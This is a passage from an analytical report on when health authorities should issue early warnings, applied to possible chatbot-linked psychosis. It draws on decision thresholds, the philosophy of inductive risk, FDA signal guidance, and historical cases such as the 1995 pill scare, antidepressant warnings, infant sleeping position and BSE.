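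### Waiting, growth and trust

The rule compares speaking now with never speaking, but an authority can also wait for a study. Suppose it is considering the advisory in the table and puts the probability of harm at 30%. Speaking now has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5. If a decisive study is due soon and waiting would lose only a quarter of the benefit, the authority could wait and speak only if the study confirms the harm. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the authority should wait, even though 30% is above the rule's 20% threshold.

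Let L be the benefit lost by waiting. Speaking now is better than waiting for a decisive study only when

p > C ÷ (C + L).

In the example, L is 10, so the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If the study's results will arrive only after all the benefit is lost, L equals B and the threshold returns to 20%.

This calculation makes waiting look better than it usually is. Studies are rarely decisive, and even one that followed 90,000 people in each group for a year could easily miss a modest rise in risk. The calculation also assumes that a false alarm does the full 10 units of harm even if the authority withdraws it as soon as the study reports. If a withdrawal could undo everything after that point, the false alarm would do only a quarter as much harm, 2.5, and the threshold would be 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 10), or 20% again. Waiting therefore helps only to the extent that a withdrawn warning leaves lasting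 damage. An authority can also issue a notice while it waits, since the notice has a much lower threshold than the advisory.

Growing exposure makes waiting more harmful. If the number of heavy users doubles steadily while the study runs, it averages one and a half times its starting level during the delay. L rises from 10 to 15, and the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. The threshold would fall less if C grew too, because a false alarm would frighten more people. But some harms of a false alarm, such as the embarrassment of retracting it, hardly depend on how many people use the product.

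A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. If that loss of trust adds 10 to the harm from a false advisory, C rises from 10 to 20 and the threshold for speaking rises from 20% to 33%. Silence can also reduce trust if people learn that the authority kept quiet about a known danger. If speaking avoids a loss of the same size, B rises from 40 to 50 and the threshold falls to 29%, still above the original 20%. Because B was originally four times C, accounting for trust raises the threshold unless concealment causes at least four times as much loss of trust as a false alarm.

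An authority that considers one signal at a time can easily miss the cumulative harm of a low threshold. Among signals that only just reach the 4.8% threshold, about 20 in every 21 will be false alarms. Each notice is worth issuing by itself, but doctors who receive 20 false alarms for every useful notice may stop reading them. If that halves the benefit of a notice, from 20 to 10, the threshold nearly doubles, to 9%.

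### Should scientists weigh the costs of error?

The evidence determines p but not the threshold C ÷ (B + C), which depends only on how bad the two mistakes would be. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should set that threshold themselves, and the dispute bears on the proper role of an agency's experts.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it:

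1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job. In Rudner's example, we would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Choosing a level of statistical significance involves the same kind of decision. A researcher who tests at the usual 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect where there is none, and Rudner thought that the size of this risk should depend on the consequences of being wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the danger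 of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting them. Scientists should instead report probabilities and let each user decide whether they are high enough, given what is at stake for that user. Suppose tests make it very probable, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for one of them. Always using the stricter standard would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. An agency that followed Jeffrey's advice would publish its estimate of the chance that heavy chatbot use worsens psychosis. A psychiatrist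 treating someone with bipolar disorder might act on a 5% chance, while a programmer who depends on a chatbot for work might wait for 60%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for the view. He also admitted that the proposal looks little like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

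For an agency, the more damaging objection is that value judgements have already shaped the probability by the time anybody reports it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed this with studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of liver tumours in rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides at least twice, and the tumour count changed each time. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as harmless would make dioxin look safer than it is, and counting every one as cancer would make it look more dangerous. Regulators who rely on the totals never see these choices. Concealing which rats had received high doses would not have helped, because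 pathologists could have recognised them from other liver damage.

Researchers make similar choices when they set a significance level or interpret a null result. With only 50 rats in each group, a dose that gave cancer to one more rat in every hundred would appear to have no effect. Douglas concluded that researchers making such choices must consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. She also argued that because the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, scientists share responsibility for the damage their mistaken statements do. She thought values bear only on how much uncertainty to tolerate and cannot count as evidence for a hypothesis.

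The chatbot studies involve similar choices. In Morrin and colleagues' survey, the clinicians agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions, so the total depends partly on what they did with the doubtful ones. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for advisers in particular, who have to put their results into a form that policymakers can use.

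If everyone in the process follows Douglas separately, however, the caution can compound. Raters might count every doubtful account as a delusion, analysts might then report the top of the resulting range, and officials might lower the threshold for speaking because psychosis is so serious. Each step is defensible, but the final statement will be more cautious than any of them intended, and none of them can tell by how much. An agency can limit this by asking researchers to publish results under both strict and lenient definitions of a case, and by allowing for the seriousness of the harm only once, when it sets the threshold. This keeps much of the appeal of Jeffrey's proposal while acknowledging that the probability still involves judgement.

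Even an open threshold reflects somebody's values, and the audience may not share them. John, a philosopher at Cambridge, calls this "epistemic risk misalignment" in *Epistemic risk paternalism* (2019). John had already argued in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015) that the consequences of error should not influence what scientists tell the general public. A scientist who advises one client can adjust the standard of proof to what that client fears, but members of the public fear different things, so no adjustment would suit them all. If scientists adjusted their standard anyway, a listener who heard that chatbots cause psychosis could not tell whether the evidence was strong or the speaker merely thought the danger was grave. John therefore proposes one fixed, high standard, because almost anyone can rely on a claim that meets it, whatever they value.

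Jeffrey's argument about the vet also counts against a high standard, because the people who lose out are those who would act on a small chance, such as the parents of a teenager with a family history of schizophrenia. But John's standard applies to what scientists assert, and a signal notice contains very modest claims. In 2023 the EMA could be certain that it was analysing about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts, even though it did not know what had caused them. An authority can therefore require near-certainty for every sentence it publishes and still speak early, if it claims little at first. This works only if readers take the notice literally. If many of them read "we are investigating" as "this is dangerous", they will come away with a claim the authority cannot support.

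In his 1965 lecture "The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?", Austin Bradford Hill, the English statistician whose work helped link smoking to lung cancer, set out nine points for judging whether an association is causal. Rosner (2015) quotes him as saying in the lecture that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this gives nobody "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the foods they liked. Like the thresholds in the table, the evidence he required increases with the harm a false alarm would cause.

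### How the FDA decides about medical devices

The FDA's *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals* (2016) sets out the agency's rules for speaking early about devices such as implants and monitors. It defines an "emerging signal" as new information that supports a causal link between a device and an injury, or a new aspect of a known link, and that could affect patients' treatment or the balance of the device's benefits and risks. The definition excludes unconfirmed or unreliable information. To decide whether to notify the public, the FDA weighs 13 factors instead of using a formula, and these factors correspond closely to the terms of the threshold rule.

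| Part of the decision | The FDA's factors | What they would mean for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | Quality of the data; strength of the evidence of cause | Detailed logs and hospital notes, but few comparison groups |
| Benefit of speaking (B) | Likelihood of harm; its severity, duration and reversibility; number of people exposed; vulnerable groups; ways to prevent or monitor it; similar devices | A severe harm, a vast number of users, and a group of patients at particular risk |
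| Cost of a false alarm (C) | Benefit of the device; alternatives to it; patients who might go without care they need | Some users rely on a chatbot for support |
| Value of waiting | Time the FDA needs to finish its assessment | Years for a large study; perhaps much less for a comparison using company records |
| What people already know | Accuracy and availability of public information | Heavy press coverage that seldom mentions other explanations |

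The possibility that patients will go without care deserves particular weight for chatbots. The FDA acknowledges that risk information without context may alarm patients into giving up a device that helps them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that specialist mental health chatbots bring small to moderate improvements in depression. Most of the reported delusions involve general-purpose chatbots, so a warning that didn't distinguish between the two kinds could drive people away from the specialist ones, which have better evidence of benefit.

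FDA staff strongly consider notifying the public about a suspected harm from a medical device when three conditions hold: the information supports a new causal association or a new aspect of a known one, the evidence is "of sufficient strength", and the information could affect patients' treatment or the device's balance of benefits and risks. They aim to make a first assessment within 30 days of receiving the information. If they decide against a notice, they aim to reconsider within 30 days of receiving substantial new information. Once they have issued a notice, they should update it at least twice a year until they reach a conclusion, even if they have learned nothing more. Staff normally tell the manufacturer shortly before publication. The FDA stresses that a notice does not mean it has concluded that the device caused the harm, or that it is advising anyone to use the device less.

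The timetable is the most useful part for other authorities to copy. An agency that decides to wait can easily let the matter drop, and the duty to reconsider when new information arrives makes that less likely. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA never defines "sufficient strength". The judgement Rudner described is implicit in that phrase, because nobody can say how much evidence is sufficient without comparing the consequences of the two errors.

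The December 2015 draft raised significant concern among device makers that the FDA would publish notices based on premature evidence, according to National Law Review. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted a critic named Beck, who called the plan "regulatory shots in the dark". Beck argued that if the FDA could speak on such slim evidence, the First Amendment should leave others equally free to do so. The parallel is weak because a company that overstates a device's benefits gains from the error, whereas the FDA usually does not gain from a false alarm.

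The FDA raised its standard in the final version a year later. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the draft had referred to a "potentially causal association", whereas the final text requires information that supports a causal one. In terms of the threshold rule, the FDA raised its lowest threshold and so accepted more missed harms in exchange for fewer false alarms, but it did not publish an estimate of either.

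The guidance's conditions are a reasonable test for general-purpose chatbots, although it does not cover them. The evidence that chatbots worsen existing psychosis would probably satisfy the first condition, because the case histories, the logs and the suspected mechanism all support the same conclusion. It would also satisfy the third, since psychiatrists could start asking patients about chatbots immediately. The decision would depend on the second condition, and to let others check its reasoning, an agency would have to say how strong the evidence needed to be.

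### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments face the same choice over much larger AI risks. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, including nominees from over 30 countries. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. On mental health, it found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular condition, but it noted research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable.

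Waiting is worthwhile when acting early could entrench a mistake. A law is hard to repeal once companies have reorganised themselves around it, so much of the damage from a mistaken law will last. A signal notice entrenches very little, because the agency can close the inquiry and publish the result. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for legislators than for an agency considering a notice, and an agency that cites it as a reason to say nothing at all is applying caution suited to more drastic measures.

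People who think that waiting for more evidence can itself do harm point out that developers hold much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe large "information asymmetries": developers know what problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, and much of this stays private. Many of the harms also fall on other people, which weakens the developer's incentive to look for them. If authorities refuse to speak until the evidence is conclusive, a company can postpone a warning by not collecting or sharing data. On this view, an authority should act early in ways that produce evidence, for example by asking hospitals to record chatbot use. A notice can also help, since clinicians who know about a possible harm will look for it. But it makes trends harder to interpret, because reports will rise after a notice even if the harm does not, as Østergaard suspected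 had happened with the Danish hospital notes.

Those who want policy tied closely to evidence reply that acting on a guess is most dangerous when the technology is changing fast. Newer models differ widely in how often they give delusional replies, so a general warning that relied on the Stanford logs, most of which came from GPT-4o, would have been too strong for some products by the time people read it. A rule written around one model's faults could also commit companies to safeguards that later models don't need. But rapid change is also a reason not to wait. If a product has changed by the time a long study is finished, the study cannot be decisive about the new version, and an authority that waits for it delays protection and learns little in return.

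Much of the disagreement is about whether better evidence will arrive without an authority asking for it. If a good study is under way and due soon, L is small and waiting can be the right choice. If nobody is running one, waiting has no end date, L grows until it equals B, and the original threshold applies again. An agency that wants to wait for a study of whether heavy chatbot use starts psychosis has to get companies and health services to take part, and set and publish a date for the result.

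## Past warnings that came too early, too late or wrong

An authority that uses the threshold rule has to guess how people will respond to its warning, and it can guess wrong. In 1995, 2004 and 2025, British and American authorities issued health warnings that critics called premature or overstated. In other cases, parents received harmful advice about infants' sleeping position and consumers heard false reassurance about British beef for years before any warning came. The problem was sometimes the evidence and sometimes the wording, advice or timing.

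### The contraceptive pill in Britain, 1995

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on drug risks, announced the findings of three new studies that no journal had yet published. The studies suggested that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain newer hormones, carried about twice the blood clot risk of older pills. The committee named seven brands, which about 1.5 million women were taking, and urged those women to finish their current cycle and then talk to a doctor. Many doctors received their letter from the regulator only after the press had reported the warning (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999, *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*). The Independent reported that callers besieged surgeries, many of which had not heard about the announcement.

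"Twice the risk" is a relative risk, which compares two rates without giving the size of either. The absolute risk was small. About 15 of every 100,000 women on the older pills had such a clot each year, so doubling the rate meant about 15 more, or one extra clot for roughly every 7,000 women. Among 1.5 million women, that is about 225 extra clots a year. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, attributed 1,167 clots and nine premature deaths a year to the newer pills. At that ratio, about two more British women would have died each year.

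Third-generation pills fell from 53% of combined-pill use before the announcement to 14% in the following three years. Estimates of how many women stopped taking any pill vary widely. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, said that 41% had stopped immediately, while a Bristol survey cited in The Independent's *The risks of telling all* found that 12% had. If the charity was describing its own clients, its figure would be too high for women in general, because those who stopped were more likely to become pregnant and need its help. The Independent also reported an estimate of 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected. Six months after the warning, a health minister told an MP who asked about its consequences that official figures were not yet available, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament.

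Prescription records suggest less disruption. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the share of pill users who were no longer prescribed any pill six months later was the same as in the previous year, and that the main change was a switch to older types. This does not rule out extra pregnancies, because a woman who threw away her pills in October and collected a new prescription in November would count as a continuing user even if she had conceived in between. The researchers recommended that doctors warn women in any future scare that a badly managed switch can lead to pregnancy.

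The committee was probably right about the clots. Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link* describes a later analysis of a large British database that confirmed the higher risk. That analysis also found fewer clots among pill users after the switch than would have been expected under the old pattern of use, although another analysis of British records found no significant change. In December 1995, Watt complained in *Was Committee on Safety of Medicines' advice arrived at lawfully?* that the committee had been hasty and had not used all the relevant data. The Chief Medical Officer defended the decision in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, citing the three independent studies.

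The worst mistakes were in the wording and the timing. The committee could have given the absolute risk and compared it with the risk of a clot in pregnancy, which is much higher than on any pill. *Third generation OCs safe, health officials say* quotes a later government statement that made this comparison. The committee could also have told doctors before the press. At 225 extra clots a year, waiting a week for the letters to arrive would have led to about four more clots, even if every woman would otherwise have switched at once. The committee had reason to expect unplanned pregnancies, because earlier pill scares had led to them, as The Independent pointed out.

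### Antidepressants and young people, 2004

American regulators faced a harder problem in 2003 and 2004, because the drugs they suspected of causing suicidal thoughts treated depression, which also causes such thoughts. The FDA had commissioned a pooled analysis of trials comparing antidepressants with a placebo in young people. Those on the drugs were 1.95 times as likely to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), about 4% compared with 2% on placebo. Most of these events were thoughts rather than attempts, and nobody in the trials died by suicide, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*.

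The FDA issued several advisories, and in October 2004 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, for all antidepressants. Newspapers simplified the message. One New York Times headline read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal".

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, used the records of about 7.5 million people in 11 health plans to measure what followed. They extended the trends from before the warnings and compared them with the actual figures in the second year afterwards. Antidepressant use was 31% below the expected level among adolescents, 24% below it among adults under 30, and 14.5% below it among older adults, whom the FDA had not warned. As a proxy for suicide attempts, Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind, mainly tranquillisers).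 These were 22% above the expected level among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. The absolute increase was small, about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people, and suicides did not change in any age group.

Critics objected to using psychotropic drug poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. They argued that most suicide attempts by young people do not involve these drugs and that most such overdoses are not suicide attempts (PsychiatryOnline, 2014). The psychiatrist Mark Olfson suggested that substance use disorders could have caused the increase, since accidental poisonings with stimulants had risen substantially. Lu and colleagues relied on an earlier validation study, which found that about 80% of psychotropic poisonings were suicide attempts but that the measure missed more than 60% of attempts.

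Lu and colleagues' own results give two further reasons for doubt. When they counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among young adults, which was the largest of any group on the original measure, disappeared. Among adolescents, antidepressant use fell further for girls than for boys (35% against 26%), but only boys had a clear increase in poisonings. If untreated depression had caused the increase, girls should have been affected at least as much. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain this pattern, but such small numbers also weaken the main finding. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, population trends cannot show whether the young people who went without antidepressants were the ones who took overdoses.

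Researchers also disagree about how long the warning's effects lasted. *Duty to Warn* defends the FDA and cites evidence that prescribing returned to its earlier level within five years, and that young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy. Lu and colleagues found that adolescents' antidepressant use was still below its 2004 level in 2010, and they cite studies that found no increase in other treatments. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argues that the warning's opponents cited population-level studies misleadingly.

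The FDA's 2004 warning about antidepressants for young patients rested on better evidence than most warnings, because it drew on randomised trials. The claim that it caused suicide attempts is weaker than its critics often suggest. The clearest failures were in the wording and the advice. In 2007 the FDA revised the warning to urge people to consider the risk of antidepressants alongside the risk of leaving depression untreated. Doctors already knew about the second risk in 2004, so the FDA could have given it equal prominence from the start. The FDA had also asked doctors to monitor young patients more closely. People acted on the frightening part of the message but largely ignored this advice, and Lu and colleagues cite research that found no increase in monitoring.

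### Acetaminophen in pregnancy, 2025

Acetaminophen, known as paracetamol in Britain and sold in the US as Tylenol, is the standard treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy. By 2025 many studies had found that children whose mothers took it were slightly more likely to be diagnosed with autism or ADHD. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* summarises a review of 46 studies, most of which reported such an association. But the fever, pain or family traits behind the drug's use might explain the difference.

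Researchers can test this by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share parents and usually a home, so the comparison rules out many other explanations. A large Swedish study had done this in 2024, as CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* recounts. The study found a small increase in autism among exposed children overall, but none when it compared siblings. Sibling studies can miss a real effect if records of drug use in each pregnancy are poor, but here they were the best available check on the earlier results.

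On September 22, 2025, the US government issued two different messages about taking acetaminophen (Tylenol) during pregnancy. At a White House briefing, President Donald Trump told pregnant women to avoid the drug because it would raise their babies' risk of autism, saying "Taking Tylenol is not good". In a letter to doctors reproduced in *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (Makary, 2025), FDA commissioner Marty Makary wrote that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies contradicted the association. He asked doctors to consider minimising the drug's use for routine low-grade fevers, but also described it as the safest over-the-counter option in pregnancy, since aspirin and ibuprofen are known to harm the fetus. CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* describes the FDA's written announcement as a substantial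 correction of the spoken claims.

Jeremy Faust of Harvard and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured the response in hospital emergency departments. According to Cobern (2026), acetaminophen orders for pregnant patients were 10% lower than expected between the briefing and December 7, with an initial drop of 16%. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) reported no change among comparable women who were not pregnant, so a general shift in prescribing is an unlikely explanation. Children's prescriptions for leucovorin, which the White House had promoted as an autism treatment, rose by 71%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, cautioned that the model did not account for the usual late-autumn rise in acetaminophen use, which may explain part of the later recovery. The analysis also covered only hospital orders, although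 most women take the drug at home, and a drop in orders does not by itself show that patients were harmed.

The case for a causal link has since weakened. A November 2025 BMJ assessment of nine systematic reviews found no association, CIDRAP reported. A January 2026 review covered in CBS News' *No link between Tylenol use in pregnancy and autism or ADHD* also found none. In June, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported another sibling comparison with the same result. In October, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) described a review in which the associations shrank when researchers concentrated on the best studies, although small ones remained in some analyses. Together these results make a large effect very unlikely but cannot exclude a tiny one.

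The US health department answered the January review by citing the concerns of Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's public health school and senior author of a 2025 review that found an association. But that review did not support the president's advice, because Baccarelli and colleagues recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, "rather than a broad limitation", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using acetaminophen during pregnancy may increase children's autism and ADHD risk*.

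The president's statement overstated the evidence and gave advice that could leave a dangerous fever untreated. Officials already had the information to avoid both mistakes, since the Swedish study was more than a year old and Makary's letter described the risks of the alternatives. The FDA's written wording was much better, but its selection of evidence was unbalanced. Its press release named two studies that had found the association and referred to the others only as "contrary studies", so readers could not tell that these included some of the strongest studies.

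### Infants' sleeping position

Parents received dangerous advice about babies' sleep for decades. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 childcare books and pamphlets available in Britain and found advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts in texts from 1943 to 1988. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. In 1958 he argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Writers repeated this theory without testing it, and Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for it.

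Researchers had evidence that front sleeping was dangerous for babies well before the advice changed. Two studies published by 1970 had compared healthy babies with babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), a sudden death that doctors cannot explain. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the two studies, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). By 1986 there were five studies comparing the front with all other positions, and the pooled odds were 3.00 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts (1.69 to 5.31).

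In 1987 the Dutch began a campaign against putting babies to sleep on their fronts, according to Robinson, a researcher for a British maternity charity. The British government launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign on December 10, 1991 (Hansard, 1991). By late 1989, a research team in Avon could already no longer find babies who routinely slept on their fronts, because families and midwives had acted on its results, Peter Fleming recalls in Bristol Health Partners' *The accidental epidemiologist*. Local cot deaths had more than halved by the time a journal published the study in July 1990. Nationally, cot deaths fell from 912 in 1991 to 456 in 1992, according to Hiley and Morley (1994).

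Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many babies died because of the delay by assuming that, without the harmful advice, the SIDS rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign. On that assumption, there were 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991, nearly 12 babies a week. They call the estimate crude. The campaign also advised parents to keep babies away from smoke and not to overheat them, so a change in sleeping position may not account for the whole fall. But SIDS rates fell so far and so fast in many countries that it is hard to doubt that sleeping position was responsible for many of the deaths.

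The 1970 evidence can look stronger in hindsight than it was. It came from two small studies, and the true effect could have been anywhere from slight to enormous. But changing the advice would have put almost no burden on parents, and the main argument against it was the untested theory about choking. By the threshold rule, even a modest probability of harm would have justified telling parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. Even if a very cautious authority had waited for the five studies available in 1986, a warning that year could still have prevented about 3,000 deaths before the campaign began, based on Gilbert and colleagues' estimate, which averages about 610 excess deaths a year.

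Several things delayed the discovery that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies. Researchers published no studies of sleeping position between 1970 and 1986, although some were collecting data. Nobody combined the first two studies, and the leader of one doubted its result because it was significant for babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which they died. Another researcher found that 85% of the babies who died in a large American study were on their fronts, but dismissed this, saying that most other babies slept that way too. He gave no data on those other babies, and without a comparison group he could not tell whether the position was dangerous.

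The advice also distorted the evidence. While experts recommended front sleeping, careful families at low risk of SIDS were more likely to adopt it, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. After the advice changed, careful families moved their babies onto their backs, and the remaining front sleepers came more often from families at higher risk. The pooled odds ratio for SIDS with front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later studies. Something similar could happen if an agency advised people to limit their chatbot use. Cautious people would cut back first, and those who carried on would probably have a higher rate of psychosis even if the product had not changed.

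The main fault was the timing, but the original recommendation was also faulty because nobody had tested it. There had been an earlier warning in 1944, when a New York pathologist reported that two thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down. The state's health department then campaigned against the position. A paediatrician rejected the suffocation theory the next year, partly because it made parents feel guilty, and the campaign did not last. Its advice was right, although the theory behind it was doubtful.

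### British beef before March 1996

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged BSE most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. That November the government banned from human food the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection.

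British ministers and officials repeated the reassurance about BSE, or mad cow disease, far more often than the caveat that came with it. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera, and the Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that scientists had identified ten cases of a new fatal brain disease, later named variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. Beef sales collapsed, and the European Union banned exports of British beef within days. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts.

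An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote, and were so worried about causing alarm that they reassured the public more than the evidence allowed. People felt betrayed when the March announcement came. The trust lost through silence can offset the benefit of avoiding a false alarm.

The government was right to ban the organs as a precaution despite weak evidence, and its main mistake was in how it described the risk. Nobody had shown in 1990 that BSE could infect people, but diseases of this type can take many years to cause symptoms, so the absence of human cases after four years did little to show that people were safe. The sick cat also suggested that the disease might cross between species. Officials could have said that they thought the risk was small but could not rule it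 out, and that they had banned the organs for this reason. That statement would still have been true after March 1996.

### How often early warnings turn out to be right

These cases don't show how often early warnings are wrong, because people remember failures and forget warnings that caused no trouble. The EMA's notice about GLP-1 drugs, for example, did not cause anything like the pill scare, so it is unlikely to appear on a list of famous mistakes. Cases where an agency rightly decided not to issue a warning are even harder to find, because nobody writes their history.

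To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to list every signal that an authority considered, including those it never made public, and find out how each one turned out. Critics rarely do this. Shoshana Weissmann, a fellow at the R Street Institute, argued in the think tank's *Surgeon general calls for social media warning labels* that the office of the surgeon general had regularly raised alarms that turned out to be wrong. Some of those alarms were wrong, but a few remembered examples can't show how regularly this happened.

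The FDA's quarterly list of potential signals is a better starting point because the agency publishes each entry before it knows how the inquiry will end. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues examined the 603 signals the FDA posted from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved about 70% of them, and nearly 80% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label.

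Regulatory action does not confirm a harm, however. An agency can add a side effect to a label because it is plausible and adding a line of text is easy, as the suicide warning on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs illustrates. When Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for independent support for a smaller sample of regulatory actions, they found it in published research or the FDA's own monitoring system for only about a third. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since many may never have been adequately studied, or the FDA may have had unpublished evidence.

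The share of drug signals that prove real therefore depends heavily on what counts as proof, and neither figure applies directly to chatbots. FDA staff list a signal only after judging that it deserves evaluation, and they draw on decades of experience with drug side effects. An agency considering its first signal about chatbots and delusions has no comparable record, so it has to estimate the probability of harm from the evidence about chatbots themselves.

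## How the 1964 smoking report was made, and who should weigh the evidence

An agency can leave that estimate to its own staff or ask outsiders to make it. The US Public Health Service, which the surgeon general then ran, tried both with cigarettes. In 1957 its leaders concluded that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and few people noticed. In January 1964 a committee of ten outside scientists reached a stronger version of the same conclusion, and it was front-page news. But officials also worked much harder to reach the public in 1964, so the committee may not fully explain the difference in attention. Reviewers in other fields later copied the committee's methods.

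### Two statements that few people noticed

By the mid-1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer through two kinds of study. Case-control studies compared the past smoking of lung cancer patients with that of similar people without the disease. Cohort studies recorded people's smoking, then followed them to see who fell ill. In 1956 two federal research institutes and two charities, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, asked six scientists to assess the evidence, which by then included 16 studies from five countries. The six concluded that it established "beyond reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were a cause of the rapid increase in one type of lung cancer.

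Surgeon General Leroy Burney stated in July 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in November 1959 he called smoking the principal factor in the increase in lung cancer. According to CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), Burney published these statements in medical journals and sent them to state health officers and the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, but not to the general public. He presented them as the opinions of the Public Health Service's leaders, and he told Congress that the service should not run a national campaign. Cigarette consumption per adult rose every year from 1955 to 1963.

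The tobacco companies had prepared for such statements in December 1953, when their executives met and agreed to fund their own research and cast doubt on the evidence against cigarettes. They mainly argued that statistics alone could never prove that smoking caused a disease, and any later review would have to answer that argument.

### A question at a press conference

On June 1, 1961, the American Public Health Association, the National Tuberculosis Association and the two charities wrote to President John F. Kennedy to ask for a commission on smoking. They wanted it to recommend ways of protecting the public that would interfere least with "the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals". Kennedy declined within the month, saying he was trying to abolish such commissions.

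*Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) is the fullest account of what followed. It is an insiders' history, since Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the eventual committee and Donald Shopland worked for it at 18. The Cancer Society's board resolved to publish its letters if the government kept ignoring it, and in January 1962 the new surgeon general, Luther Terry, met the four organisations. Terry proposed an expert committee to his department in February and again in April, when he could cite the Royal College of Physicians in London, which had just blamed cigarettes for lung cancer and bronchitis. The department did not respond to either proposal.

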